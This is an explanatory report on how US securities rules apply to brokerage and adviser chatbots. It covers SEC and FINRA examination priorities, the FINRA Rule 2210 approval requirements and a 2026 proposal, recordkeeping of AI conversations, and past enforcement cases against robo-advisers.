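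*Observations on the SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities* (Tang and Schmieder, 2025) noted that the 2026 list left out some earlier topics, including advisers' economic incentives when recommending products. That topic is back in the priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will check whether financial incentives compromise advisers' impartiality, and whether a product's risks, costs and time horizon fit the client. They will also look at advisers that have changed their business models, which could include one that has just moved its clients to a chatbot.

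For broker-dealers, Almazora reports that reviews under Regulation Best Interest will focus on rollovers, the choice of account, how firms evaluate reasonable alternatives, and whether they weigh costs. Examiners will look more closely at recommendations to older investors and retirement savers. A chatbot that offers the 61-year-old a button to transfer her plan money would raise nearly all of these issues, so an examiner could have reason to review it even without a particular interest in AI.

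In announcing its 2027 examination priorities on October 23, the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" among its areas of focus. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. The term therefore does not indicate how capable a system is, and it covers a brokerage's ordinary chatbot.

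Hunter cites the law firm Morrison Foerster's observation that the 2026 priorities stressed what firms said about their AI, while the 2027 priorities put more weight on how firms defend against AI-enabled threats such as faked voices. Examiners may still examine advice from chatbots, because the SEC says its list is not exhaustive and separately names supervision and investment recommendations as areas of focus.

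Examiners also want proof that a firm follows its procedures. On the day it released the 2027 priorities, the SEC reached a $175,000 settlement with an adviser that had failed to implement its programme for preventing identity theft. The Division also plans to use AI in its examinations to supplement examiners' judgment. An examiner who obtains a year of a chatbot's conversations could use such tools to search all of them for unsuitable advice, including those the firm's reviewers never sampled.

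## Must a person approve each answer before it is sent?

A person usually does not have to approve each answer before it is sent. At a broker-dealer, a registered principal generally has to approve a message in advance only if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days and recommends or promotes something. An answer that a chatbot composes for one customer normally does not need this approval, even if she relies on it to decide what to do with her savings. In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting firms choose which messages need advance approval, but the old rule is still in force. Investment advisers have no general requirement to approve messages in advance.

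### How Rule 2210 sorts messages

The rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, divides written messages, including electronic ones, into three categories according to who receives them.

| Category | Who receives the message | Must a principal approve it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days | No, but the firm must supervise it under Rule 3110 |
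| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | No, if the firm has written review procedures, trains its staff in them and checks that they follow them |

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not she has an account at the firm. Institutional investors include banks, government bodies and many retirement plans with at least 100 participants, but not the participants themselves. If the manager of such a plan asks a brokerage's chatbot about growth funds, the answer is an institutional communication, but the same answer to a participant is not. The firm can't treat its answer to the manager as institutional if it has reason to believe that he will pass it on to employees.

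Some retail communications need no advance approval, provided the firm supervises them as it does correspondence. The most useful exception for a chatbot covers messages that neither make a financial or investment recommendation nor otherwise promote the firm's products or services. In its published answers on the rule, FINRA gives general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts as examples. A chatbot can therefore explain how a 401(k) plan works to any number of people without anyone approving the text first. If it also recommends the firm's own retirement account, this exception no longer applies.

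Another exception covers messages posted on an "online interactive electronic forum", such as status updates on social media. This exception looks like a weak basis for exempting everything a brokerage's chatbot writes, even though a chat window is interactive and electronic. FINRA's previous rule classed forum posts as public appearances, and a private conversation doesn't seem to be one. FINRA also tells firms to consider how many people receive a chatbot's messages, which would be largely pointless if every chat were exempt.

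### One answer, forty customers

FINRA posted two answers about AI on May 10, 2024. One says that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on the nature and number of the recipients, and that the firm must supervise them accordingly. The other says that a firm is responsible for what it sends, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Neither explains how to count recipients when the wording changes from one customer to the next.

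A chatbot might tell customers that a particular growth fund is a good choice for people who are comfortable with risk. That message at least promotes the fund, so the exception for non-promotional messages doesn't apply. If ten customers receive it, it is correspondence, and nobody has to approve it in advance.

Over the next three weeks, the same text reaches 30 other customers. It is now a retail communication, and a principal should have approved it before the firm used it. But the firm may not have known the text would reach a 26th customer until it did, when it was too late to approve it in advance. The 30-day period can span two calendar months, so 15 customers in late March and 15 in early April can count together. The definition is based on the number of recipients and includes nothing about senders. If 30 human advisers at a brokerage each send one client the same paragraph from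 a model, the firm has probably issued a retail communication without any of the advisers noticing.

Suppose the chatbot makes the same point about the same fund to 30 customers, but words it differently each time. The rule doesn't define when two texts count as the same communication, so these messages could be 30 pieces of correspondence under a literal reading or one retail communication under a reading based on substance.

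FINRA's treatment of similar problems slightly favours the second reading. A firm that has filed a retail communication with FINRA need not file it again unless it makes a material change, and FINRA does not count a new colour scheme or page format as material. FINRA also treats a seminar script as a retail communication if a firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. But the first rule covers filing rather than approval, and a chatbot that generates each answer afresh has no script.

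The literal reading would exempt nearly everything a language model writes from prior approval. If a model picks its most likely word 90% of the time, the chance that a 100-word answer consists entirely of such words is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Long answers will rarely be identical unless the firm sets the temperature near zero or offers buttons with ready-made questions. A firm could avoid this requirement by making its chatbot less consistent, which can't be what FINRA intended. The substantive reading is hard to apply, though, because someone has to decide which of thousands of answers are alike, and nobody can do that until the chatbot has written them.

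A cautious brokerage could have a principal approve standard descriptions of the funds it offers, use ordinary software to insert them word for word, and supervise the rest of each answer as correspondence. FINRA has not said whether that would be enough. Filing requirements also depend on whether an answer counts as correspondence or a retail communication. A firm must file a retail communication that promotes a specific mutual fund or exchange-traded fund with FINRA within ten business days of first use. A brokerage in its first year of membership must file retail communications for its public website ten business days *before* using them, which is impossible for answers that a model writes on the spot.

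### Standards for every answer

Rule 2210's main content standards apply to all three categories, so a chatbot's answer to one customer can break the rule even if nobody had to approve it. Every message must be fair and balanced. It may not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims, or omit a material fact if the omission would mislead. A link to a fund's fact sheet can supply further detail, but FINRA does not let firms use links to correct a message that is misleading on its face.

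The rule also restricts forecasts. A chatbot may illustrate the arithmetic of growth, for example by showing that $240,000 growing at 5% a year becomes $264,600 after two years. It may not say that a fund will probably return 5%, even if the fund later does. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes a new exception for projections, which the SEC approved in October 2026. A firm using it must have procedures for matching projections to their audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and record the source. FINRA says such projections should go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, so the exception offers little to a chatbot open to every customer.

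PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed even this limited change, arguing that projections of future returns are misleading in most circumstances.

### The July 2026 proposal

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on July 9, proposes to drop the requirement that a principal approve each retail communication before use. Each firm would instead write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of retail communication need advance approval. If the procedures let some messages go out unreviewed, the firm would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow the procedures. It would also have to keep evidence of these steps and give it to FINRA on request. These rules would closely resemble the existing ones for institutional communications. Research reports for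 retail investors would still need a principal's review before use.

The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, and says that the list is not exhaustive:

1. the nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including people who were paid for the content or endorsed it
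3. whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party
5. whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and the method of distribution
8. any history of problems with the firm's or its staff's communications

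A chatbot's list of an affiliate's growth funds, with their past returns, would raise at least three of these concerns, while its explanation of what a bond is would raise almost none. The second factor is hard to apply to a language model, which has no professional qualifications, so FINRA suggests considering the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. The factors are not weighted, and two firms could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

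FINRA gives two main reasons why prior approval is poorly suited to AI-generated messages. A firm can't tell which standard applies until it knows how many people will receive a message and whether it recommends or promotes something. AI can also produce messages quickly and in large numbers. If a chatbot wrote 50,000 answers a day that needed approval, and each took a minute to read, the firm would need about 104 principals reading for eight hours a day. Customers would also have to wait for every reply.

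Under the proposal, the problem of the 30 wordings would matter much less, because firms would supervise all types of message under similar standards. Very little would change for the 61-year-old, because the answer telling her that a growth fund sounds like a good fit goes to her alone. That makes it correspondence, which needs no advance approval under either version of the rule. A bland advertisement to 30 people needs a principal's approval even though advice about one person's $240,000 does not, which may seem strange. The justification is that Regulation Best Interest already governs the advice, although that rule doesn't require anyone to check it beforehand either.

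The notice is encouraging but vague about using AI to review messages. It says generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them, and it repeats FINRA's earlier advice on governance. It also reports the view that mandatory approval by a principal is "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to review or approve messages. But it does not say that a model may replace the principal, and firms' procedures would still have to provide for review by a qualified principal. Under the present rule, a model can sort messages for a principal but can't approve them.

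FINRA would also stop requiring some disclosures in retail communications that recommend a security, including whether the person who prepared the message has a financial interest in that security. It would rely on the general content standards instead, and the separate disclosure obligation in Regulation Best Interest would remain.

FINRA admits that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications, but expects no material loss of investor protection. Its filing data offer some support for relaxing the rule. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications after first use, and FINRA's staff found that 10% did not fully comply, in some cases for technical reasons. The rule requires approval before filing, so a principal should have approved all of them, yet many faults still got through. The data don't show how many worse messages principals stopped, and a firm would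 need to know that before giving up prior approval.

### Support, criticism and the rule in force

Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts to modernise this area in more than a decade. Part of the industry had wanted a similar change. In 2025, Robinhood urged FINRA to align Rule 2210 with the SEC's marketing rule for advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025).

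Comments on the proposal closed on September 11, 2026. Some supporters wanted much more detail. Matt Collins asked whether a firm would have to review every AI-generated item to judge its risk or could rely on a documented sampling method, and how FINRA would decide whether the sampling was adequate. Judging risk is the hardest practical question about the proposal, because a firm that reviews messages according to their risk must estimate that risk before anyone has read them. For a chatbot, that probably means sorting conversations by the customer's question or having software screen the draft answers.

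Jaime Arroyave, a consultant who had run compliance technology at a broker-dealer, strongly supported the change but thought FINRA had paid too little attention to AI that reviews messages. Arroyave wanted firms to validate the reviewing model, log which version evaluated each message, track its errors and set clear thresholds for passing messages to a person. Otherwise, Arroyave warned, firms might deploy automation that "fails quietly while technically fulfilling the rule on paper". Arroyave also wanted people to review slang and ambiguous language by default, arguing that current models can't interpret them reliably. Arroyave's letter includes examples but no test results, and today's models probably understand a phrase like "I got murdered on that position" better than Arroyave suggests.

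Before the proposal appeared, the state regulators' association, NASAA (2025), told FINRA that changes to its rules should be narrow and put investor protection first.

FINRA does not appear to have taken any further public step on the proposal by early December 2026. It would normally have to file the change with the SEC, which would invite comments and decide whether to approve it. The October change on projections took about eight months from filing to approval, and FINRA had first raised that idea in 2017. For now, the approval requirement in Rule 2210 applies to every broker-dealer, including those whose customers talk to a chatbot.

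### Advisers and the Marketing Rule

Advisers registered with the SEC follow its Marketing Rule, Rule 206(4)-1 under the Advisers Act. Under that rule, an advertisement is mainly a message to more than one person that offers the adviser's services to prospective clients or new advisory services to existing ones. Testimonials and endorsements that the adviser pays for also count.

Most of what Origin's chatbot tells a client about her own savings is advice, not advertising, and Origin's fiduciary duty governs it. A message becomes an advertisement if it gives visitors reasons to sign up or encourages existing clients to add another advisory service. Changing the wording for each person is unlikely to prevent this. The SEC's position on this point is clearer than anything FINRA has said about chatbots. When the SEC adopted its marketing rule in December 2020, it said that algorithm-based messages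 nominally addressed to one person still count as advertisements if the adviser sends them widely.

An offer to a single person can also be an advertisement if it includes hypothetical performance, such as a projected return, unless that person asked for the figures without prompting. The adviser must then have policies to ensure that such figures are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. Almazora reports that in 2024 the SEC fined five advisers that advertised hypothetical performance without such policies. Advertisements must also present the adviser's past recommendations fairly, and the adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing it can support its factual claims if the SEC asks.

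In 2019, the SEC proposed requiring a designated employee to review and approve most advertisements before use. Commenters objected to the burden, and the SEC left the requirement out of the final rule, relying instead on advisers' existing duty to adopt and implement compliance policies. An adviser can still choose prior approval as one of those policies. If it does and then lets its chatbot advertise without approval, it risks violating the compliance rule by not following its own procedures.

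A company registered as both a broker-dealer and an adviser could use one chatbot for both businesses. A principal must approve the text before the chatbot promotes a brokerage account to 30 people, but the Marketing Rule requires no such approval for promoting an advisory service. The company may find it easier to apply the brokerage standard to both than to work out during a conversation which business the chatbot is representing.

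## What must be recorded?

A firm must keep the questions customers ask its chatbot about investments and the answers they receive. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also keep the material the model used to produce an answer, such as hidden instructions and retrieved documents. An examiner may need that material to judge the advice.

### How long each record must last

Broker-dealers follow two SEC rules under the Securities Exchange Act. Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) lists the records a firm must create. Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) lists the records it must keep and for how long. FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* adds a default retention period for FINRA records that have no other specified period. SEC-registered advisers follow Rule 204-2 under the Advisers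 Act (eCFR, *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*).

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received and sent that relate to the firm's "business as such" | Broker-dealer | Three years |
| Information collected from and given to a retail customer under Regulation Best Interest | Broker-dealer | Six years after the firm collected or gave it, or after the account closed if that came first |
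| Compliance and supervisory manuals, with every revision | Broker-dealer | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| FINRA records with no other period | Broker-dealer | Six years |
| Written messages about advice given or proposed, orders, and movements of money or securities | Adviser | Five years from the end of the fiscal year |

One conversation can fall under two of these periods. Suppose the 61-year-old asked a brokerage's chatbot about her retirement savings on March 10, 2026. The brokerage must keep her message for three years, until March 2029, but it must keep the age and retirement date she gave in it until March 2032, because it used them for a recommendation. Keeping the whole conversation for six years is safest unless software copies every such fact into a separate record. An adviser whose fiscal year ends in December would have to keep the conversation until the end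 of 2031.

For Regulation Best Interest, Rule 17a-3 requires a firm to keep a record of "all information collected from and provided to the retail customer" and the name of the employee, if any, who is responsible for the account. It doesn't require the firm to write down why it chose a fund, so a brokerage can have complete records and still be unable to show that it had a reasonable basis for its advice. If a customer won't reveal her debts, the rule excuses the gap in the record, but the care obligation still applies.

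The brokerage also needs an account record with the customer's income, net worth and investment objectives. When it learns that her objectives have changed, it has 30 days to send her an updated copy. She might mention the change in passing during a chat, for instance by saying that she now cares more about income than growth, so a person or software has to notice such remarks.

An adviser's record of each order must identify "the person connected with the investment adviser who recommended the transaction". Unlike the requirement for brokers, this one does not include the words "if any", yet there may be no such person when a model recommended the trade. The adviser could name the model and the employee in charge of it, but the SEC has not said whether that would be enough.

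### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

A broker-dealer can store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"), or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original record. The SEC added the audit-trail option when it amended its recordkeeping rule in October 2022.

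The choice between WORM storage and an audit trail matters for chatbots because many let a user edit her question and replace the old answer with a new one. If the database keeps only the final version, the brokerage loses the answer she read first, which may be the one she acted on. A WORM system would have to store both answers. An audit trail would show the replacement and let the brokerage restore the first answer.

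Advisers have more freedom. They must index their electronic records, keep duplicates, and have procedures that reasonably protect the records from loss, alteration and destruction, but they need neither WORM storage nor an audit trail. Daly (2025), in *Remarks To The American Bar Association's Federal Regulation Of Securities Committee*, counted the old insistence on WORM storage on CD-ROMs among regulators' past missteps. He added that the advisers' rule "still reflects a paper-based mindset". (He was not speaking for the Commission.)

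An outside company that stores a broker-dealer's records must file a written undertaking with the SEC to let examiners see them. The company can file a less demanding undertaking if the broker-dealer can access the records without its help. A software start-up that supplies a chatbot may not know about this requirement. It may be simpler for the broker-dealer to copy each conversation into the archive that already holds its e-mail.

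### Which parts of a conversation are records?

The duty to keep records is clearest for the customer's question and the model's answer. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists chat messages as an example of communications that relate to a firm's business as such. According to McGuireWoods (2025), FINRA's December 2025 oversight report emphasised retaining chatbot communications, and Covington also reads the retention requirements as covering a chatbot's output. An adviser's duty is narrower because Rule 204-2 lists particular subjects. The adviser must keep a chat about whether to buy a growth fund, but need not keep one about a forgotten password.

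Much of what must be recorded depends on whether an exchange with software counts as a communication. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* argues that it does, partly because FINRA holds firms responsible for what their AI tools write. This argument is convincing for an answer to a customer but less so for an employee's private exchange with a model, because FINRA was describing content that firms "distribute or make available". Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) describes the matter as uncertain and suggests that firms treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default.

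Suppose an adviser asks a model for three replies to the 61-year-old, sends the most cautious one and discards the others. She must keep the reply she sent. Rule 204-2 also covers advice "proposed to be given", which seems to include the discarded drafts, but only if they are written communications that she received or sent. She received them if the model counts as a correspondent. However, the text of the rule fits better with treating the model as a tool like a word processor, in which case the drafts are not records, just as sentences she typed and deleted would not be. Her firm might still want to keep them as evidence that she rejects bad drafts.

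The case for keeping the hidden instructions is stronger, although no customer receives them. Rule 17a-4 counts inter-office memoranda as communications, and separately requires a broker-dealer to keep the manuals that describe its compliance policies. Unlike an instruction to sound friendly, an instruction never to recommend leveraged funds to customers over 60 is close to a compliance policy. Even if the law does not require a firm to keep the instructions, deleting them would be unwise, because they may be its best evidence that it did not steer customers to its own funds.

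A fact sheet that the chatbot shows the customer is information provided to her, so a brokerage must keep it with the record of its recommendation. If the fact sheet is given only to the model, no rule clearly covers it, even though a wrong fee in the answer may have come from it.

The case for treating the model's intermediate reasoning as a record is the weakest. The customer usually doesn't see it, and some suppliers give firms only a summary, so a firm may have no full text to preserve. The reasoning could also mislead an examiner, because it may not reflect what determined the answer.

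### Meeting notes written by AI

Rule 204-2 covers written communications, so an adviser generally doesn't have to record a telephone call with a client. But software that transcribes and summarises the call creates a document. Baker Donelson's *RIAs Should Proceed with Caution When Using AI Tools* concludes that the rule probably covers such transcripts and summaries, though it notes that the SEC has issued no formal guidance on them. Cooley argues with more certainty that an adviser using an AI notetaker is creating records, whether or not it realises this, because the legal definition of a record includes transcribed information "whether expressed in ordinary or machine language".

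Even if a summary is a record, Rule 204-2 does not necessarily require an adviser to keep it. The relevant item on the rule's list covers communications received or sent. SteelEye's *Are AI Summaries, Copilot Insights and Meeting Transcriptions Discoverable?* describes a narrow reading under which a summary that stays inside the firm is not covered. The rule clearly covers a summary that discusses the adviser's advice if she e-mails it to the client.

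Stark & Stark's *AI Transcripts and Investment Advisers* recommends keeping the original transcripts and summaries and noting any errors. This is sensible even if the narrow reading is right. Suppose a client says that she couldn't stand another year like 2022, and the summary describes her as comfortable with losses. If the adviser overwrites the summary, nobody can later tell whether the adviser corrected a software error or changed the record to suit the advice.

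Daly, an SEC official, said in February 2026 that the agency had not clarified which electronic communications the advisers' rule covers, according to MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*. Tunstall reports that Daly quoted a 2005 speech in which the SEC's general counsel raised much the same questions, such as whether e-mails count as correspondence. Daly called the years since then "a lost generation of limited progress".

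### Why the words may not be enough

An examiner who has the question and the answer can see what the firm told the customer, but not what led the model to write it. The obvious test is to ask the model again. Suppose it recommends moving the money 20% of the time and keeping it where it is the other 80%. If the examiner asks the identical question ten times, the chance that the model never recommends the move is

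$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If a model gives a bad answer to a question once in 200 tries on average, asking it 100 more times will produce no bad answers 61% of the time. A good answer on the second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the first was good.

The model may also no longer exist, because suppliers retire old versions and a brokerage that rents its model usually has no copy to run. An examiner in 2028 might have to put the 61-year-old's question to a newer model that would have answered differently. The fund's fee, its past returns and her account balance will have changed too, so repeating the question would test the current service rather than the one she used.

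Under Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer must keep reports that flag unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months or be able to produce them on request. If the firm has changed its computer system and can't regenerate a report, it must produce the parameters it originally used. The record-keeping rules don't require a firm to regenerate a chatbot conversation, but a firm could take a similar approach by saving the inputs and settings behind each answer. The logs of prompts, outputs and model versions that FINRA suggests would include much of this information.

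A brokerage that wanted to be able to explain its advice in the 61-year-old's conversation would keep the records below. Neither regulator has published such a list, so the last column reflects the text of the rules and the disputes over them.

| What the brokerage keeps | Question it would answer in an examination | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages and every answer she saw, including replaced ones, with times | What did she ask, and what did the firm tell her? | Yes |
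| The facts she gave about her age, savings and retirement date | What did the firm know about her? | Yes, if it made a recommendation |
| The questions she declined to answer | Did the firm try to find out about her spending and debts? | Yes, if the chatbot asked them in writing |
| The disclosures and fund documents shown to her | Did she learn about costs and conflicts in time? | Yes |
| The hidden instructions in force at that moment | Did the firm steer the model towards its own funds? | Disputed |
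| The documents the model retrieved, with their dates | Did a wrong fee come from the data or from the model? | Disputed, unless she saw them |
| The list of funds and fees the model received | Did the firm consider reasonable alternatives? | Disputed |
| The model's name, version and settings | Had the firm tested the version that answered her? | No rule names these |
| The name of any reviewer, the date and the outcome | Did anyone check the answer, and what did they do about it? | Yes, if someone reviewed it |
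| Her transfer order and its time | Did she act on the answer? | Yes |

Storage need not be a great burden. If 50,000 conversations a day draw on the same 20 fact sheets, the brokerage can store each version of a fact sheet once and note which version the model read in each conversation. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the archive will contain many details of people's debts, illnesses and divorces. Duane Morris points out that amended SEC privacy rules require firms to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data.

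### Fines for messages that nobody kept

The SEC can punish a firm for missing records without showing that any customer lost money, because failing to keep them is itself the violation. Between 2021 and 2025 it punished many firms whose employees discussed business "off-channel", mostly by text message or WhatsApp on their own phones. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $125 million and admitted that its staff, including supervisors, had used such channels. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, puts the total at more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. One of the last rounds, in January 2025, cost a dozen firms $63 million.

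Fund companies think the SEC has punished asset managers far too harshly, and ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls the penalties "vastly disproportionate". The complaint has some force where the lost messages were trivial. But the absence of proven harm is partly a result of the violation, since an examiner can't find unsuitable advice in messages that no longer exist.

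K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) reports signs that off-channel cases are no longer a priority for the SEC under Atkins, but warns that the rules remain in force as written. The agenda, published by early July 2026, lists two record-keeping proposals with a target date of October. One would reconsider which electronic communications advisers must keep and take account of newer technology. The other would clarify what "business as such" means for broker-dealers. K&L Gates hopes the proposals will also settle the status of AI records, but considers the SEC's target dates aspirational. The SEC's *Rulemaking Activity* shows that by September the agency had proposed other items from the agenda, including one on electronic delivery of documents, but neither of these two. It does not appear to have published them by early December.

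The industry's preferred reform would leave a gap in the records kept about chatbots. In October 2025, SIFMA (2025) asked the SEC to narrow its recordkeeping rules and add safe harbours. According to Gibson Dunn, SIFMA believes the rules were originally meant to cover only written, formal, client-facing messages about the substance of the business. On that view, a brokerage would still keep the chatbot's advice to the 61-year-old, but it could probably delete the hidden instructions, the discarded drafts and any internal summary, which might be the only evidence of why she got that advice.

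The off-channel cases are also a warning about employees who use chatbots that their firm hasn't approved. Suppose a broker pastes the 61-year-old customer's finances into a personal ChatGPT account, asks whether a growth fund would be suitable, and copies part of the reply into an e-mail from her work address. The firm's archive will contain the e-mail, but not the broker's question or the warning about risk that she cut from the reply. If her exchange with ChatGPT is a communication about the firm's business, the firm has much the same problem as with a WhatsApp message. If ChatGPT is only a tool, the firm's communication records may be complete, but the broker is still relying on a model that nobody at the firm has tested, and the customer's private information is in an account the firm doesn't control.

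A ban on unapproved chatbots is unlikely to be enough, since J.P. Morgan's staff used unapproved channels despite being told not to. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests training staff and giving them approved AI tools. These tools can archive every exchange automatically, but brokers must find them good enough to use instead of the chatbots on their phones.

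## What did regulators punish in robo-advisers?

US regulators have punished robo-advisers mainly for untrue statements about their software. They have also brought cases over hidden conflicts of interest and badly supervised models, but almost none over whether the advice suited the customer. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a case over investment advice written by a language model, so the robo-adviser cases are the best guide to how a regulator would handle one, though they concern software that follows fixed rules.

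The SEC (2018) announced its first two cases against robo-advisers, Wealthfront and Hedgeable, on the same day in December 2018. The table lists both cases and the main later ones. It also includes AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Robinhood, which relied on automated decisions but were not robo-advisers.

| Firm and year | Main fault | Penalty | What clients received |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Concealed a coding error | $25 million | $217 million |
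| Wealthfront, 2018 | Software did less than the firm said | $250,000 | A copy of the order |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Misleading performance figures | $80,000 | Nothing |
| Robinhood, 2021 | Software approved risky accounts with little oversight | $57 million, which also covered other faults | About $12.6 million plus interest |
| Wahed Invest, 2022 | Promised rebalancing never happened; undisclosed conflict | $300,000 | A copy of the order |
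| Schwab, 2022 | Undisclosed conflict over cash | $135 million | $187 million, including the penalty |
| Betterment, 2023 | Software did less than the firm said | $9 million | The penalty |
| Delphia, 2024 | False claims about AI | $225,000 | Nothing |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | False claims about AI | $175,000 | Nothing |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Left known weaknesses in its models | $90 million | $165 million, repaid voluntarily |
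| Ally Invest, 2026 | Undisclosed conflict over cash | $500,000 | A copy of the order |

FINRA fined Robinhood under FINRA rules. The SEC brought the other cases, mostly under Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which forbids practices that operate as a fraud on clients, even if the firm was only negligent. In many of these cases the SEC also charged the firm with breaching the compliance rule, because its written procedures were missing or inadequate. Several orders state that the firm broke the law "willfully", which a footnote defines as knowing what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

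### Software that did less than the firm promised

Two of these cases concern tax-loss harvesting. If a client's fund falls from $10,000 to $9,000, the software sells it and buys a similar fund, giving her a $1,000 loss to set against taxable gains elsewhere. At a tax rate of 15%, she saves $150 that year. But if she buys the same fund back within 30 days, the trade is a "wash sale" and she can't use the loss yet.

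Wealthfront falsely told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might cause a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the firm had not programmed its software to do this. Wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade, and they occurred in at least 31% of the programme's accounts between October 2012 and May 2016. The harm was modest, since wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, but Wealthfront had no adequate procedure for checking its descriptions against what the software did.

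Betterment promised to scan clients' accounts for losses every trading day, and its software did so until January 2016, when the firm switched to every other day because of limits on trading volume. The firm promised daily scans again in a January 2017 post on its website, and some of its marketing still did so in 2019. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes two further problems. Clients who combined Betterment's own portfolio with another manager's got less tax-loss harvesting because the software avoided wash sales between the two, and Betterment hadn't told them this. Two coding errors also switched the service off for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. One error lasted nearly three years, and Betterment learned of both only after inquiries from outside the firm.

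The SEC put the total loss at about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, or roughly $160 per account. Betterment (2023) said that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested. Even if accurate, that overall percentage is of little use for judging the effect on clients whose service was off for years.

Wahed Invest, which offers investments that comply with Islamic law, told clients that it periodically rebalanced their portfolios, meaning that it restored the intended mix after prices moved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) found that the company did no rebalancing from September 2018 to July 2019 and had no policy for doing so. During the same period, the company announced two funds of its own that did not exist.

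### Conflicts of interest in the settings

Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory or hidden fees. It kept part of each portfolio in cash, moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash allocation would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosure and marketing procedures.

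Ally Invest's product was similar. From September 2019, Ally kept 30% of each "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash and charged no advisory fee. An outside broker held the cash, earned interest on it and passed part of that interest to Ally's affiliated brokerage. A client with a $10,000 account would have $3,000 in cash. If that cash earned one percentage point less than it could have elsewhere, she would lose $30 a year, the same as a 0.3% fee on the whole account.

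The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) accepts that Ally considered several factors in choosing 30%. Ally was at fault because one of those factors was making up for the lost fee, and it didn't tell clients this until August 2025. Ally also said it managed portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, which weighs expected return against risk, but it applied the theory only to the other 70%. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of "No-Fee" Robo-Advisors* notes that the SEC made no finding of harm to investors. A firm can therefore be punished over a setting it could perhaps have justified if it had given the real reason.

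Wahed also had a conflict of interest. In July 2019 it sold its clients' individual shares and put more than $13 million of their money into a new exchange-traded fund that it managed. This earned it extra fees from some accounts and made the fund more attractive to other investors. Clients learned of the firm's role in the fund only after the transfer, so they had no chance to refuse.

### Procedures that did not cover the software

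Hedgeable published a chart comparing its clients' returns with those of two rival robo-advisers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), the chart covered just 22 accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104 others. Hedgeable included only accounts open for a full calendar year, and clients who stay that long are more likely to have done well. It estimated the rivals' returns from information on their websites. It also presented a two-year return of 4.2% as an annual figure, when the annual return was 2.07%.

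The firm's compliance manual required the chief compliance officer to approve written communications before employees sent them to investors. But the manual didn't cover the website or social media, which were the core of the business, and the compliance officer didn't know that social media posts counted as marketing. A brokerage would make the same mistake today if its procedures covered advisers' e-mails but not its chatbot. The SEC's third robo-adviser case, against Emperor Investments, also concerned misleading performance marketing and ended in a $25,000 fine, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021).

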